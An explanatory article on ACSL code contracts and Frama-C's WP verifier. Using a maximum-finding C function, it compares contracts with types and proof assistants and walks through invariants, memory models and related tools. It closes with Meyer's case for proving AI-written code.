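# Code contracts such as ACSL between type checking and proof assistants, and their use for AI-written code

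## What a contract says that a type does not

A code contract is a logical statement that a programmer attaches to source code, usually to a single function. Its *precondition* is what the caller must ensure before the call, and its *postcondition* is what the function guarantees when it returns. Languages such as Eiffel, Dafny and SPARK (a restricted form of Ada for critical software) have their own syntax for contracts. C does not, so programmers write C contracts in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language, inside comments that compilers ignore.

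A common description of contracts is that they are a middle ground. On one side is type checking, which every C compiler does and which costs the programmer almost nothing. On the other are proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, in which a person or an AI builds a mathematical proof and a small core program checks every step. One short C function is enough to show what lies between them:

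```c
int max_of(const int *a, int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

It should return the largest of the `n` integers that start at address `a`.

### What the C type leaves open

The first line of the function gives its type. A compiler can use this to check that callers pass an integer pointer and an integer, and treat the result as an integer.

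The type leaves much unspecified. If `n` is zero, the function still reads `a[0]`, which may not exist. The pointer may be null, point to freed memory, or point to only three cells when `n` is ten. Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues (2022) point out in *ACSL*, an earlier edition of the language's manual, that C has no language support for even the simplest facts about memory, such as the size of an allocated block. A Java array stores its length, but in C the programmer passes the length as a separate argument, and nothing in the type ties `n` to `a`. The type also doesn't specify which value the function should return, so a function whose body is just `return 0;` has the same type as the correct one.

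`const` stops the function body from writing to the array through `a`, but the cast `(int *)a` yields an ordinary pointer to the same cells. The coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University forbid such casts because they let a program modify the object. If the object itself was defined as `const`, the C standard makes the write undefined behaviour, but SEI notes that some compilers accept the write without a warning. `const` also restricts only what the function does through this one pointer, so the function can still change any global variable in scope.

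### The contract, clause by clause

Here is an ACSL contract for `max_of`, close to one that Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, builds up for a nearly identical function:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result;
    ensures  \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result;
*/
int max_of(const int *a, int n);
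```

The `requires` lines make up the precondition, and the `ensures` lines make up the postcondition. The `assigns` line is the *frame condition*, which lists the memory a function may change.

The contract includes `requires n > 0` because an empty array has no largest element. Without this clause, no implementation could meet the contract, because when `n` is zero the last clause is false whatever the function returns. The caller must ensure that `n` is positive, so the body doesn't need to test for an empty array.

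`\valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1))` means that the cells from `a[0]` to `a[n-1]` lie inside allocated memory. Prevosto's tutorial uses the stronger `\valid`, which also means that the program may write to the cells, according to the current manual, *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language* (Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026). A function that only reads should not require write access, since that would exclude callers with a table of constants in read-only memory. `\valid_read` does not guarantee that the cells are initialised. A stricter contract would add `\initialized`, a separate ACSL predicate for memory that already holds a value.

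The need for `assigns \nothing` is easy to miss. Prevosto describes an implementation that sets every cell of the array to zero and then returns zero. Every element is then at most the result, and some element equals it, so both `ensures` clauses hold even though the function has erased the caller's data. A programmer could instead add a clause that each `a[i]` equals `\old(a[i])`, its value before the call, but would then need a similar clause for every global variable in the program. The frame condition covers them all at once. Baudin and colleagues warn that if the programmer omits it and the verifier has only the function's declaration, the function may have changed everything, and proving anything about the code that calls it becomes impossible in practice.

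Both `ensures` clauses are necessary. A function that always returned the largest value an `int` can hold would satisfy the upper bound, and one that always returned `a[0]` would satisfy the existence clause. Together, the clauses allow exactly one answer. If r and s both satisfy them, each is an element of the array and at least as large as every element, so r ≤ s and s ≤ r, and therefore r = s. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example program for the Dafny language, includes this argument as a lemma named `MaximumIsUnique`, which the Dafny tool checks along with the code. Returning the position of the largest element instead of its value can simplify the contract, as in Debian's *array_max.c*, a solution to the first challenge of a verification competition. Once the position is known to be in range, the upper bound suffices, because every position in range holds an element of the array.

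A contract binds the caller as well as the function. Code that calls `max_of` must establish that `n` is positive and the cells are readable. It can then rely on the postcondition, without reference to the function's body. If the loop is later replaced with a faster one that meets the same contract, no caller's proof has to change.

Proving the *absence of run-time errors* is a more modest goal than proving that code meets its contract. It shows only that the code never overflows, reads out of bounds or uses uninitialised data. If the caller has initialised the array, a body that returns `a[0]` has no run-time errors under this precondition but is still wrong. Overflow matters to both goals, because numbers in ACSL clauses are unbounded integers, while a C `int` has a largest value. Prevosto shows a function that sums the squares of an array's elements. The code looks correct but does not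 meet its contract, because for large elements the machine's sum overflows and the mathematical sum does not. The programmer has to add preconditions that keep the numbers small. `max_of` avoids the problem because it only compares elements.

### Hoare triples and termination

Logicians write a contract together with its code as a *Hoare triple*:

{P} S {Q}

Here P is the precondition, S the program and Q the postcondition. For `max_of`, P is the conjunction of the two `requires` clauses, S is the body, and Q is the conjunction of the two `ensures` clauses with one more statement, that every existing memory cell has the value it had before the call. (The notation has shifted since Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced it in 1969 as P{Q}R, with Q for the program.)

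The triple has two readings. Under *partial correctness*, if S starts in a state where P holds and terminates, then Q holds at the end. *Total correctness* also requires that S terminates. Total correctness can be proved by proving partial correctness and termination separately (York University, *Program Correctness*, lecture slides).

Hoare's worked example shows that a program can be proved correct in this sense and still never finish. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. For 7 divided by 2 it ends with r = 1 and q = 3. Assuming only that the variables are non-negative integers, Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, but this doesn't violate the theorem, which covers only runs that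 end. Hoare called this property "conditional" correctness and described it as necessary but not sufficient. He thought it was worth proving that a program had no infinite loops, but that it was probably better to rely on the machine for a warning when a program hit other limits of the implementation.

An ACSL contract without a termination clause has `terminates \true` by default, so the programmer must also prove that the function always returns. Under partial correctness alone, an infinite loop would satisfy the contract for `max_of`.

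### One run and every run

A contract's clauses can be checked while the program runs or proved to hold for all runs. For example, if `max_of` returns 9 for the array 3, 9, 4, a runtime check tests that no element exceeds 9 and that one element equals it. Frama-C, the C analysis platform that includes ACSL, supports runtime checking for an executable subset of the language, which Frama-C's *E-ACSL* defines. For proofs, *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C* (Frade, 2022) defines a property as valid at a point in a program when it is valid on every execution that passes through that point.

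If a programmer starts `m` at 0 instead of `a[0]` and begins the loop at the first element, the function still returns the right answer for every array with at least one non-negative element, and a contract check on any of those runs succeeds. On the array −5, −2 the function returns 0, which satisfies the upper bound but violates the existence clause. A run-time check catches the mistake only if somebody runs the function on such an array. A proof attempt fails at once, because the proof must also cover arrays with only negative elements. Testing every input is not feasible, because an array of just ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible contents, about 2 × 10⁹⁶.

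### Solvers, assistants and the same property as a theorem

Most tools prove a contract in two steps. First, an *automatic verifier*, such as Frama-C's WP component or the Dafny tool, translates the code and its contract into *proof obligations*, logical formulas that must all be true for the code to meet the contract. One obligation for `max_of` is roughly that if each of the first i elements is at most m, and a[i] is also at most m, then each of the first i + 1 elements is at most m. The verifier then passes each formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that tries to decide automatically whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data always holds. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne writes that the solver turns a creative problem into a computational one. Wayne dates the first modern solver to Stanford in 1998 and the change in practice to around 2006, when Microsoft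 Research released Z3.

A loop may run any number of times, so the programmer usually has to come up with a *loop invariant* for the verifier, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For `max_of`, the main invariant is that `m` is the largest of the elements seen so far. Prevosto's version of the function has five invariants and two lines of *ghost code*, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler ignores. The two lines declare and update a variable that records the position of the largest element so far. Contracts, loop invariants and ghost code are all called *annotations*.

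Solvers also fail to prove some true formulas. A programmer can then add hints or move to a proof assistant. Frama-C's short introduction to ACSL, *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, lists Alt-Ergo, Z3 and CVC4 as solvers for WP, and Coq for interactive proof.

Someone who started in a proof assistant would state the property of `max_of` as a theorem. In Lean it could read:

```lean
theorem maxOf_correct (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
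    maxOf a ∈ a ∧ ∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ maxOf a
```

For every non-empty list of integers `a`, `maxOf a` is a member of the list, and every member is at most `maxOf a`. The hypothesis `h` corresponds to `n > 0`, and the conclusion combines the two `ensures` clauses. There are no memory clauses because `maxOf` is a mathematical function on lists, so it involves no pointers that could dangle and cannot overwrite anything. Proving a theorem about the C function itself would require first defining C's memory and statements in Lean, and the theorem would again need the clauses about readable and unchanged memory cells.

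Wayne describes separate theorems, embedded contracts and types as the three main ways of specifying code. A rich enough type system can express the same property in the type of the result, so that `maxOf` returns an integer together with evidence that it is the largest. In practice, the three differ less in their mathematics than in where the property is stated and who or what must prove it.

### From Hoare to ACSL

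Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to three papers: Alan Turing's on checking a large routine (1949), Robert Floyd's on assigning meanings to programs (1967), and Hoare's (1969). Hoare took his treatment essentially from Floyd, as he acknowledged, and applied it to program text instead of flowcharts. His paper gives one rule for each form of statement, so a proof about a program is built from proofs about its parts. It leaves out arrays and subroutines, which Hoare thought would cause no great trouble in a simple language, and pointers, which he listed among the features that "present real difficulty". `max_of` takes a pointer, and two of the five lines in its contract are only about memory.

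According to Wayne, the first programming language with such assertions built in was Euclid, in the 1970s. Bertrand Meyer introduced the word "contract" in the 1980s, when he made preconditions and postconditions part of the Eiffel language and of a general method called *design by contract*. That method guided the Java Modeling Language (JML), which puts contracts for Java in comments. According to the 2026 manual by Baudin and colleagues, JML inspired the annotation language of Caduceus, a tool for proving properties of C programs, and ACSL was modeled mainly on Caduceus. ACSL is still in active use, and Alberti, Antignac and colleagues published the latest release of Frama-C on 26 July 2026 (*package frama-c*, 2026).

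JML's designers wanted contracts that a program could check as it ran if proof failed. But Baudin and colleagues explain in the 2022 ACSL manual that they chose not to limit what annotations could express, even when a program could not evaluate them as it ran. They accepted that a person would sometimes have to finish the proof by hand in an assistant such as Coq.

### Three quantities behind the "middle ground"

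Calling contracts a middle ground makes three claims: about what a programmer can state, how much human work contracts take, and how much one has to trust.

It is fairly clear that contracts can express more than types and less than proof assistants. *Reducing the Usability Barrier to Specification and Verification* (Schiller, 2014) uses the example of a method that withdraws money from a bank account. A plain type specifies only that the amount is a number. A *refinement type*, a type narrowed by a logical condition, can add that the amount lies between zero and the balance. A contract can add that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. Function contracts are also limited, because they relate the state at the start of a call to the state at its end. The 2022 ACSL manual lists "liveness" properties, such as a server eventually answering every request, as a possible extension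 that programmers can only sometimes simulate with ghost variables. In a proof assistant, one can state anything that mathematics can express, including that a compiler never mistranslates any program.

The work also increases from types to contracts to proof assistants, at least when people do it. The type of `max_of` takes one line, which C requires anyway. The contract adds five more, and an automatic proof also needs the loop invariants. In a proof assistant, the author has to supply much more of the argument. Wayne gives the example that a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c is not built into a prover, so somebody has to prove it, assume it or find it in a library. Schiller sees the various forms of specification as different trade-offs between expressiveness and the burden of writing annotations.

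On the third quantity, trust, a contract proved by solvers leaves more machinery to trust than either a type check or a proof assistant does, so it is not a midpoint between them. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it says. Hoare already saw that a proved program also depends on its compiler and hardware, and hoped that proofs about those too would leave a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". An automatic verifier adds its own translation into formulas and the solver, which is a large and intricate program. It may also add assumptions that the programmer wrote. The 2026 manual includes a small example, a sign function with two axioms: it is 1 for every number at or above zero, and −1 for every number at or below zero. At zero these give 1 = −1, and from a contradiction a solver can prove any contract. Baudin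 and colleagues leave it to the user to keep axioms consistent. A proof assistant reduces the machinery to its small core, though a person must still carefully read the definitions, the statement of the theorem and any model of C that the proof rests on. A type check relies on a compiler that the programmer has to trust in any case.

### Four positions

People disagree about how best to establish that code is correct largely because they weigh these quantities differently. Advocates of proved contracts want programmers to write contracts and let automatic verifiers prove them, which they consider the best use of limited human effort. Advocates of run-time contracts would write much the same clauses but check them while the program runs, which takes far less work but cannot give certainty about all runs. Others would put more of the conditions into types, which every compilation checks without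 a separate tool. A fourth group would go straight to a proof assistant, arguing that its proofs depend on the least machinery and that AI may take over the labour that kept people away.

People disagree about whether working programmers can write, read and maintain contracts. This matters less to someone who expects AI models to write the annotations, but whether the models can do so is also disputed. If they can, a harder question is whether a contract that a tool has proved is the one its author meant. It is also unclear how much work the annotations and proofs would take for an operating system or a cryptographic library, since `max_of` has only five lines of code.

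## The case for proving contracts automatically

Advocates of proved contracts rely on automatic verifiers, but these still need human help. *Deductive Proof using Frama-C* (Blanchard, 2025), a lecture course by one of the developers of Frama-C's WP, begins with Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what the program computes. Every practical method therefore has a limitation. Testing covers only some runs. Abstract interpretation, which computes a range of possible values for each variable, covers all runs but is inexact, so it can raise false alarms. Proving contracts is not fully automatic, because a person has to write the annotations.

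### From statements to formulas

WP is short for *weakest precondition*. For a statement S and a property Q that should hold after it, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition on the state before S that guarantees Q afterwards. Three rules cover code without loops or calls:

- wp(x = e, Q) = Q with e in place of x
- wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q))
- wp(if (b) S₁ else S₂, Q) = (b → wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬b → wp(S₂, Q))

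The assignment rule works backwards. If x should be positive after `x = x + 1`, then x + 1 must be positive before it, so the rule replaces every x in the postcondition Q with x + 1. For a sequence of statements, the tool starts at the last one and works up. For a conditional, it produces one requirement per branch.

The loop body of `max_of` is `if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];`. Suppose we want a[i] ≤ m to hold after it runs. In the branch that assigns to `m`, the requirement becomes a[i] ≤ a[i], which is always true. In the other branch nothing changes, and the failed test already means that a[i] ≤ m. The weakest precondition is therefore "true", meaning that a[i] ≤ m holds after the statement whatever the state before it.

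To check a function with precondition P and postcondition Q, WP computes W = wp(body, Q) and produces the proof obligation P ⇒ W. If WP applied the rule for conditionals literally, it would copy Q into both branches, and a function with twenty `if` statements in a row would produce about a million copies. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) describes how WP avoids this by giving each variable a new logical name in each branch and adding equations where the branches meet. The calculation then grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

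WP's built-in simplifier, Qed, proves the easy obligations. WP sends the rest to an SMT solver, by default Alt-Ergo with a limit of two seconds per obligation. *SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) explains that a verifier usually gives the solver the hypotheses together with the *negation* of the goal. If the solver returns "unsat", no values satisfy all of these at once, and the goal is proved. If it finds such values, returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the goal stays unproved.

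### Why a loop needs an invariant

The number of passes through a loop usually depends on the input, so the tool can't simply push Q back through the body a fixed number of times. Blanchard notes that finding an invariant is equivalent to proving Q by induction, which is hard in general. WP therefore relies on the programmer for an invariant J and applies this rule:

wp(while (b) S, Q) = J ∧ ∀x₁…xₖ. ((J ∧ b → wp(S, J)) ∧ (J ∧ ¬b → Q))

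Here x₁…xₖ are the variables that the loop changes. J must hold when the loop starts (entry). A pass that begins with J and b both true must end with J true (preservation). When b becomes false, J must imply Q (exit). The "for all" makes the rule strict because it discards the variables' earlier values and allows any values that satisfy J, so any fact that J omits is lost.

Frade says the difficulty is finding an invariant that is strong enough to prove the postcondition but not so strong that it can't be proved itself. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of algorithms from several areas of computer science, calls this step "crucial and delicate", but also reports that invariants follow a set of standard patterns. This is encouraging for advocates of contracts, since people can learn patterns and tools can suggest them. The survey also defends invariants as documentation, mentioning the view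 that nobody can understand a loop without knowing its invariant.

### Proving `max_of`

One common pattern is to take the postcondition and replace the final bound with the loop counter. For `max_of` this gives almost everything:

```c
int m = a[0];
/*@ loop invariant Range:       1 <= i <= n;
    loop invariant UpperSoFar:  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
    loop invariant MemberSoFar: \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
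    loop assigns i, m;
    loop variant n - i; */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
return m;
```

ACSL allows names on clauses, so the contract's two `ensures` clauses can be named `Upper` and `Member` to match. The `loop assigns` line is the loop's frame condition, which limits changes to `i` and `m`, so every fact about the array from before the loop stays available. The `loop variant` is the termination measure, an integer that is never negative at the start of a pass and decreases with every pass.

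The loop invariants hold before the first pass, when i = 1 and m = a[0]. `Range` becomes 1 ≤ 1 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition n > 0. The only index below 1 is 0, so `UpperSoFar` becomes a[0] ≤ a[0]. `MemberSoFar` holds with k = 0.

**Preservation.** Assume the three invariants and i < n. Working backwards, WP first replaces i with i + 1 because of `i++`, and then applies the conditional rule. `Range` requires i + 1 ≤ n, which follows from i < n because both are integers. For the other two invariants there are two cases:

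- If a[i] > m, the new maximum is a[i]. Every earlier element was at most m and is therefore less than a[i], and a[i] is at most itself. The new maximum is in the array at position i.
- If a[i] ≤ m, then m stays the same. The earlier elements were already at most m, and now a[i] is too. The position that held m before still holds it.

The solver finds the same argument by refutation. In the first case, it looks for an index k below i + 1 with a[k] > a[i]. Any such k is either less than i or equal to i. If k < i, then a[k] ≤ m < a[i], a contradiction. If k = i, then a[i] > a[i], also a contradiction.

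When the loop exits, i ≥ n. `Range` gives i ≤ n, so i = n. Replacing i with n and taking m as the result turns `UpperSoFar` into `Upper` and `MemberSoFar` into `Member`.

The loop terminates because a pass begins only if i < n, so n − i is at least 1, and `i++` lowers it by one. The body writes only to the local variables `i` and `m`, so the frame condition `assigns \nothing` also holds.

On the array {3, 7, 5} the values are:

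| Moment | i | m | Elements seen | n − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After the first pass (7 > 3) | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| After the second pass (5 ≤ 7) | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 5 | 0 |

The invariants hold in every row, and the function returns 7. The preservation proof covers the step from any row to the next, for any array.

According to the WP manual, each loop invariant produces two obligations, each integer variant produces two, and each postcondition produces one. `max_of` therefore has ten obligations, not counting those for the frame conditions and run-time checks.

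The variant is there to catch loops that never end. One of Blanchard's exercises is a function that multiplies x by y through repeated addition but never increments its counter `i`. If x is positive, "i = 0 and x > 0" is a valid invariant. It contradicts the exit condition i ≥ x, so under partial correctness the tool could prove any postcondition. But no variant exists, because the counter never changes.

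### What the tool reports when an invariant is missing

Suppose the programmer forgets `MemberSoFar`. Entry and preservation still succeed for the other two invariants, and so does the proof of `Upper`. For `Member`, WP reports a line of this form:

```text
[wp] [Unknown] typed_max_of_ensures_Member (Alt-Ergo)
```

The code and the contract are both correct. But for the array {3, 7, 5}, the remaining invariants also allow a final state with i = 3 and m = 100, since 100 is at least as large as every element. The program can never reach this state.

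The same line appears if the programmer keeps `MemberSoFar` but leaves out `i <= n`. The formulas then allow the loop to stop at i = 5 with m equal to a[4], a cell beyond the end of the array. Frade also lists a bug in the code, a wrong contract, and a goal too complex for the solver as possible causes of a failed proof. WP can request a counterexample from solvers that support it. This would help here, because a value such as m = 100 would show which fact is missing, but the manual warns that the values may not be enough to make the obligation false.

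More of the proof fails when there are no invariants at all. Frade runs WP on a binary search that has a full contract but no loop annotations, and seven obligations remain unproved, all of them in the loop or after it.

Wrong invariants are also common. In *Newbie question*, on Frama-C's old mailing list, a person named Claude (not the AI model) corrected the annotations of a function much like `max_of`. One invariant covered the elements up to and including index `i`, when it should have stopped at `i - 1`. The same mistake in `max_of` would make the invariant false on entry to the loop, since for {3, 7, 5} it would require 7 ≤ 3 before the loop had read the 7. The loop in the mailing-list function also moved the pointer `p` along the array, so an invariant about `p[j]` referred to a different cell after each pass. The corrected version uses `\at(p,Pre)`, the value of `p` at the start of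 the function.

### Replacing a call with its contract

Blanchard gives the rule by which WP uses a contract in place of the called function's body. In simplified form it is:

wp(f(t), Q) = P_f ∧ ∀v. (Q_f → Q)

P_f and Q_f are the precondition and postcondition of f with the actual arguments filled in, and v stands for new, unknown values of everything in f's frame condition. WP proves the precondition, discards all facts about memory that f may change, and then assumes the postcondition. Consider this code, in which `limit` is a global variable:

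```c
limit = 10;
int b[3] = {3, 7, 5};
int r = max_of(b, 3);
//@ assert r == 7 && limit == 10;
```

WP has to prove that 3 > 0 and that the three cells are readable. The frame condition is empty, so `b` and `limit` keep their values. `Upper` then implies that r is at least 7, and `Member` implies that r is 3, 7 or 5, so r = 7.

The discarding step matters more for a function that writes to memory. Blanchard's example starts with a = 2 and b = 4 and calls `swap(&a, &b)`, whose frame condition lists both targets. WP replaces a and b with unknown values constrained only by the postcondition, which requires each to equal the other's old value. From this, WP derives a = 4 and b = 2.

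If a function's contract is too weak, a verifier can prove little about calls to it, even when the body makes the result obvious. Frade gives the example of a two-argument `max` whose contract states only that the result is at least as large as each argument. WP proves that the function meets this contract but fails to prove that `max(4, 2)` equals 4, because 5 would also satisfy the contract.

The method is modular because WP checks each function separately and assumes that every other function meets its contract. Changing a contract therefore affects every caller. One risk of checking functions separately is a contradictory precondition. If a programmer requires both n > 0 and n < 0, WP can prove any body correct, and the mistake shows up only when some caller can't meet the precondition. WP's optional "smoke tests" try to prove "false" from the precondition and warn if they succeed. The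 manual describes them as a best effort, since a solver may miss a contradiction.

### What C adds

The proof so far treats `a[i]` as a plain mathematical value and leaves out run-time errors. Blanchard counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard, which are situations where the program may do anything.

By default, WP assumes that no runtime errors occur. With the option `-wp-rte`, it inserts an assertion before each operation that could cause one and proves those assertions too. For `max_of` this adds four assertions, one for each of the three array reads and one for overflow in `i++`. The precondition and `Range` imply that the cells are readable, and `i++` can't overflow because `i < n` and `n` is itself an `int`.

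The manual's `swap` example shows the difference. Without the option, WP proves all four goals for a contract that has two postconditions and doesn't require valid pointers, and it prints a warning that the run-time checks are missing. Turning on the option and adding a validity precondition and a frame condition raises the total to ten goals: the two postconditions, four memory accesses, two parts of the frame condition, and the checks that the function terminates and doesn't exit the program. Even then, WP reports that it has skipped checks for unaligned pointers and invalid function pointers.

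These generated checks find real mistakes. Frade's `abs` function returns `-x` for negative `x`, and WP proves its contract at once. With run-time checks on, one goal out of four fails. The smallest 32-bit integer is −2³¹ and the largest is 2³¹ − 1, so negating the smallest overflows. Adding `requires x > INT_MIN` fixes the proof. In the binary search, after Frade adds invariants that keep the bounds inside the array, an overflow check still fails on `(low + high) / 2`. The same bug was reported in Java's standard library in 2006, and the usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`.

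Pointers also undermine the assignment rule. After `p = &x; x = x + 1;`, a programmer might assert that `*p >= 0`. The formula `*p >= 0` doesn't contain `x`, so substituting x + 1 for x leaves it unchanged, even though the assignment did change `*p`. WP needs a *memory model*, a translation of C's memory into mathematical objects:

- The *Hoare model* gives each C variable one logical variable. Formulas are short, but it can't represent reading or writing through a pointer.
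- The *Typed model*, WP's default, represents memory as several large arrays, with separate ones for integers, floating-point numbers and pointers. A pointer becomes an index into an array. This handles most ordinary code, but not a program that casts an `int` pointer to a `char` pointer to inspect individual bytes.
- The *Bytes model* represents every byte. It is experimental, and the manual calls it "super costly for proof".

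In practice WP uses the Hoare model for variables whose address the program never takes, and the Typed model for the rest. This combination depends on assumptions that certain regions of memory do not overlap. WP prints these assumptions but proves them only under an experimental option, so without that option the proof rests on unchecked premises unless the user verifies them separately.

Programmers also have to state for themselves that pointers refer to separate memory. One of Frade's functions writes 10 to `*a` and 20 to `*b`, and its contract specifies that they hold those values afterward. WP correctly fails to prove this, because if both pointers hold the same address, `*a` ends up as 20. The contract needs the precondition `a != b`. For larger memory regions, ACSL has the predicate `\separated`.

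WP translates signed arithmetic into arithmetic on unbounded integers, relying on the overflow checks to justify this, and models unsigned arithmetic as wrapping around, as in C. Treating every number as a fixed-length string of bits would be more direct, but the resulting problems are often much harder to solve. Ke and colleagues give the example of 0 ≤ t·y ≤ d·y for 0 ≤ t ≤ d and y ≥ 0. This is a simple fact about integers, but with bit strings it involves finite-width multiplication, which may have little structure for the solver to use.

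### Ghost code, lemmas and behaviours

When the solver fails on a true obligation, the programmer can supply more of the argument, for example with *ghost code*. Baudin and colleagues specify in the ACSL manual that ghost code may modify only ghost variables, so it can't affect what the program computes. With a ghost variable p for the position of the maximum, as in Prevosto's version, the invariant "some element equals m" becomes a[p] = m, so the solver doesn't have to find the position.

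Proving that a loop adds up an array takes more help. Ke and colleagues suggest a ghost array P in which P[i] is the sum of the first i elements. The prover then only has to establish P[i+1] = P[i] + a[i] for each pass, instead of one formula about the whole sum.

A *lemma* is a general fact that the programmer states once and later proofs can use. For example, if each element of an array is at most the next one, then any earlier element is at most any later one. Proving this requires induction on the distance between the two positions, which SMT solvers generally don't attempt unaided. WP generates an obligation for each lemma, and a person can prove it in Coq if the solvers fail. An *axiom* looks similar, but WP accepts it without proof.

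*Behaviours* split a contract into cases, each with its own postcondition and an `assumes` clause that defines when the case applies. Frade gives students a version of `abs` to repair, in which one behaviour covers x > 0 and another covers x < 0. The contract also includes `complete behaviors`, which requires the cases to cover every permitted input. WP can't prove this because neither case covers zero. Similarly, `disjoint behaviors` requires that no two cases overlap.

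Cases can also allow weaker preconditions. A binary search in Frama-C's ACSL manual can be called on an unsorted array. If it returns a position, the value is at that position whether or not the array is sorted. Only the guarantee that −1 means "not present" assumes a sorted array. WP doesn't fully support cases yet. Blanchard warns that it can prove a separate frame condition for each case but can't use it when checking callers, and recommends a single global one.

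### SPARK, Dafny and Verus

The same mechanism works for other languages, and much of the annotation that C requires comes from C itself. Verus, a verifier for Rust, needs a shorter contract for the same function:

```rust
fn max_of(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: i32)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= r,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() && a[k] == r,
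```

A Rust vector carries its length, and Rust's ownership rules guarantee that a shared reference to it is valid and that the function can't change the vector through that reference. Verus therefore needs no counterpart to ACSL's `\valid_read` and `assigns \nothing` clauses. A function that does write takes a mutable reference, and Rust guarantees that no other live reference reaches the same data, so contracts rarely need to state separation. Verus also checks for overflow without a special option, but programmers still write loop invariants. Verus covers only part of Rust, and code outside that part needs contracts that Verus assumes without proof.

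In SPARK, as in the rest of Ada, an array carries its bounds, and each parameter has a mode that specifies whether the function may read it, write it or both. SPARK also restricts pointers and forbids harmful overlap between parameters. GNATprove, its verifier, always generates the checks for run-time errors. ACSL and SPARK also differ in what a frame condition means. According to Frama-C's ACSL manual, a function in ACSL may write to an unlisted location if it restores the old value before returning, whereas SPARK's data-flow contracts count every write. WP is stricter than ACSL and accepts only writes to listed locations.

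Dafny is a language designed for verification from the start. Its integers are unbounded by default and its sequences are mathematical values, so Debian's *maximum.dfy* has one precondition, two postconditions and nothing about memory. A method that changes an existing array needs a `modifies` clause. If the programmer leaves it out, the method isn't allowed to change any existing object, which is safer than ACSL's default. Dafny compiles to languages such as C#, Java and Go, but the team has to write the source in Dafny. ACSL, at the other extreme, requires the most annotation but works on existing C code.

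### Assurance in steps

Advocates like contracts mainly because a team can keep its language and choose how much to prove. In Frama-C's introduction to ACSL, Baudin and colleagues observe that many experts recommend thinking in contracts but leave them to comments or run-time assertions. ACSL is meant for writing these contracts in a form that tools can use. A project can annotate one function at a time and still ship the same program. It can also combine methods. The WP manual describes proving some annotations with WP and others with Eva, Frama-C's abstract-interpretation tool.

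AdaCore, the company behind GNATprove, and the defence and aerospace group Thales described this progression for SPARK as five levels:

1. *Stone*: the code stays within the SPARK subset.
2. *Bronze*: the program reads no uninitialised variable and its data flows as declared.
3. *Silver*: the program has no run-time errors.
4. *Gold*: the tool proves selected key properties.
5. *Platinum*: the tool proves the full functional contract.

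The steps differ in how much a person has to write. Four lines of annotation are enough to show that `max_of` has no run-time errors: the two `requires` lines, the loop's frame condition and the invariant 1 ≤ i. The full proof takes ten lines, five in the contract and five on the loop, for a function of six lines. A team might reasonably prove the absence of run-time errors everywhere and write the full proof's annotations only where a wrong result would be dangerous. Prevosto expects most real specifications to be partial, and notes that a library function needs a more complete specification than a function that a single program calls in a known context.

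Advocates also argue that automatic proving leaves the routine steps to the solver. The preservation proof for `max_of` is a case split followed by elementary inequalities, and in a proof assistant a person would traditionally have had to direct each step. Here the person supplies the idea that `m` is the largest element so far, and the solver works through the steps. This depends on the solver succeeding. Critics answer that small edits can break proofs and that users have to trust the solver, which is a large program.

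The phrase "a language engineers use" also needs some qualification, because the July 2026 version of WP supports only part of C and ACSL. It lacks ACSL's clauses for allocating and freeing memory, has limited support for function pointers, and rejects loops built with `goto`, which its developers stopped supporting because of bugs that made proofs unsound. Code for embedded controllers often avoids dynamic allocation, so it fits these limits better than a typical desktop program.

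### Meyer's case for contracts drafted by AI

Bertrand Meyer, who introduced the word "contract" with Eiffel, argues that AI-written code makes proof more necessary and also more affordable. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, borrows a calculation from Edsger Dijkstra's notes of 1970. If a system has N modules, each correct with probability p, and their errors are independent, the whole system is correct with probability pᴺ. For 1,000 modules that are each 99.9% likely to be correct:

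0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 5,000 modules the figure is below 1%. For a system of 1,000 modules to have a 99% chance of being correct, each module would have to be about 99.999% likely to be correct. Meyer concludes that even a very good method can't come close to guaranteeing a realistic system if the modules it produces are only probably correct. A successful proof, by contrast, is certain "within the limits of the theory and the tools".

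The 37% figure depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If they tend to occur together, for instance because one model implemented the same requirement wrongly in many places, the chance that no module has a mistake is higher. In the extreme case where all modules fail together, it is 99.9%. The calculation also applies to human programmers, and people do use software with known bugs. Meyer answers this last point by separating three kinds of software. "Casual" programs, such as a demo for investors, can tolerate errors, and he considers AI-generated code a spectacular achievement for them. "Acute" systems, whose failure could be catastrophic, and the large middle class of "business" software can't be shipped until someone has fixed the critical bugs.

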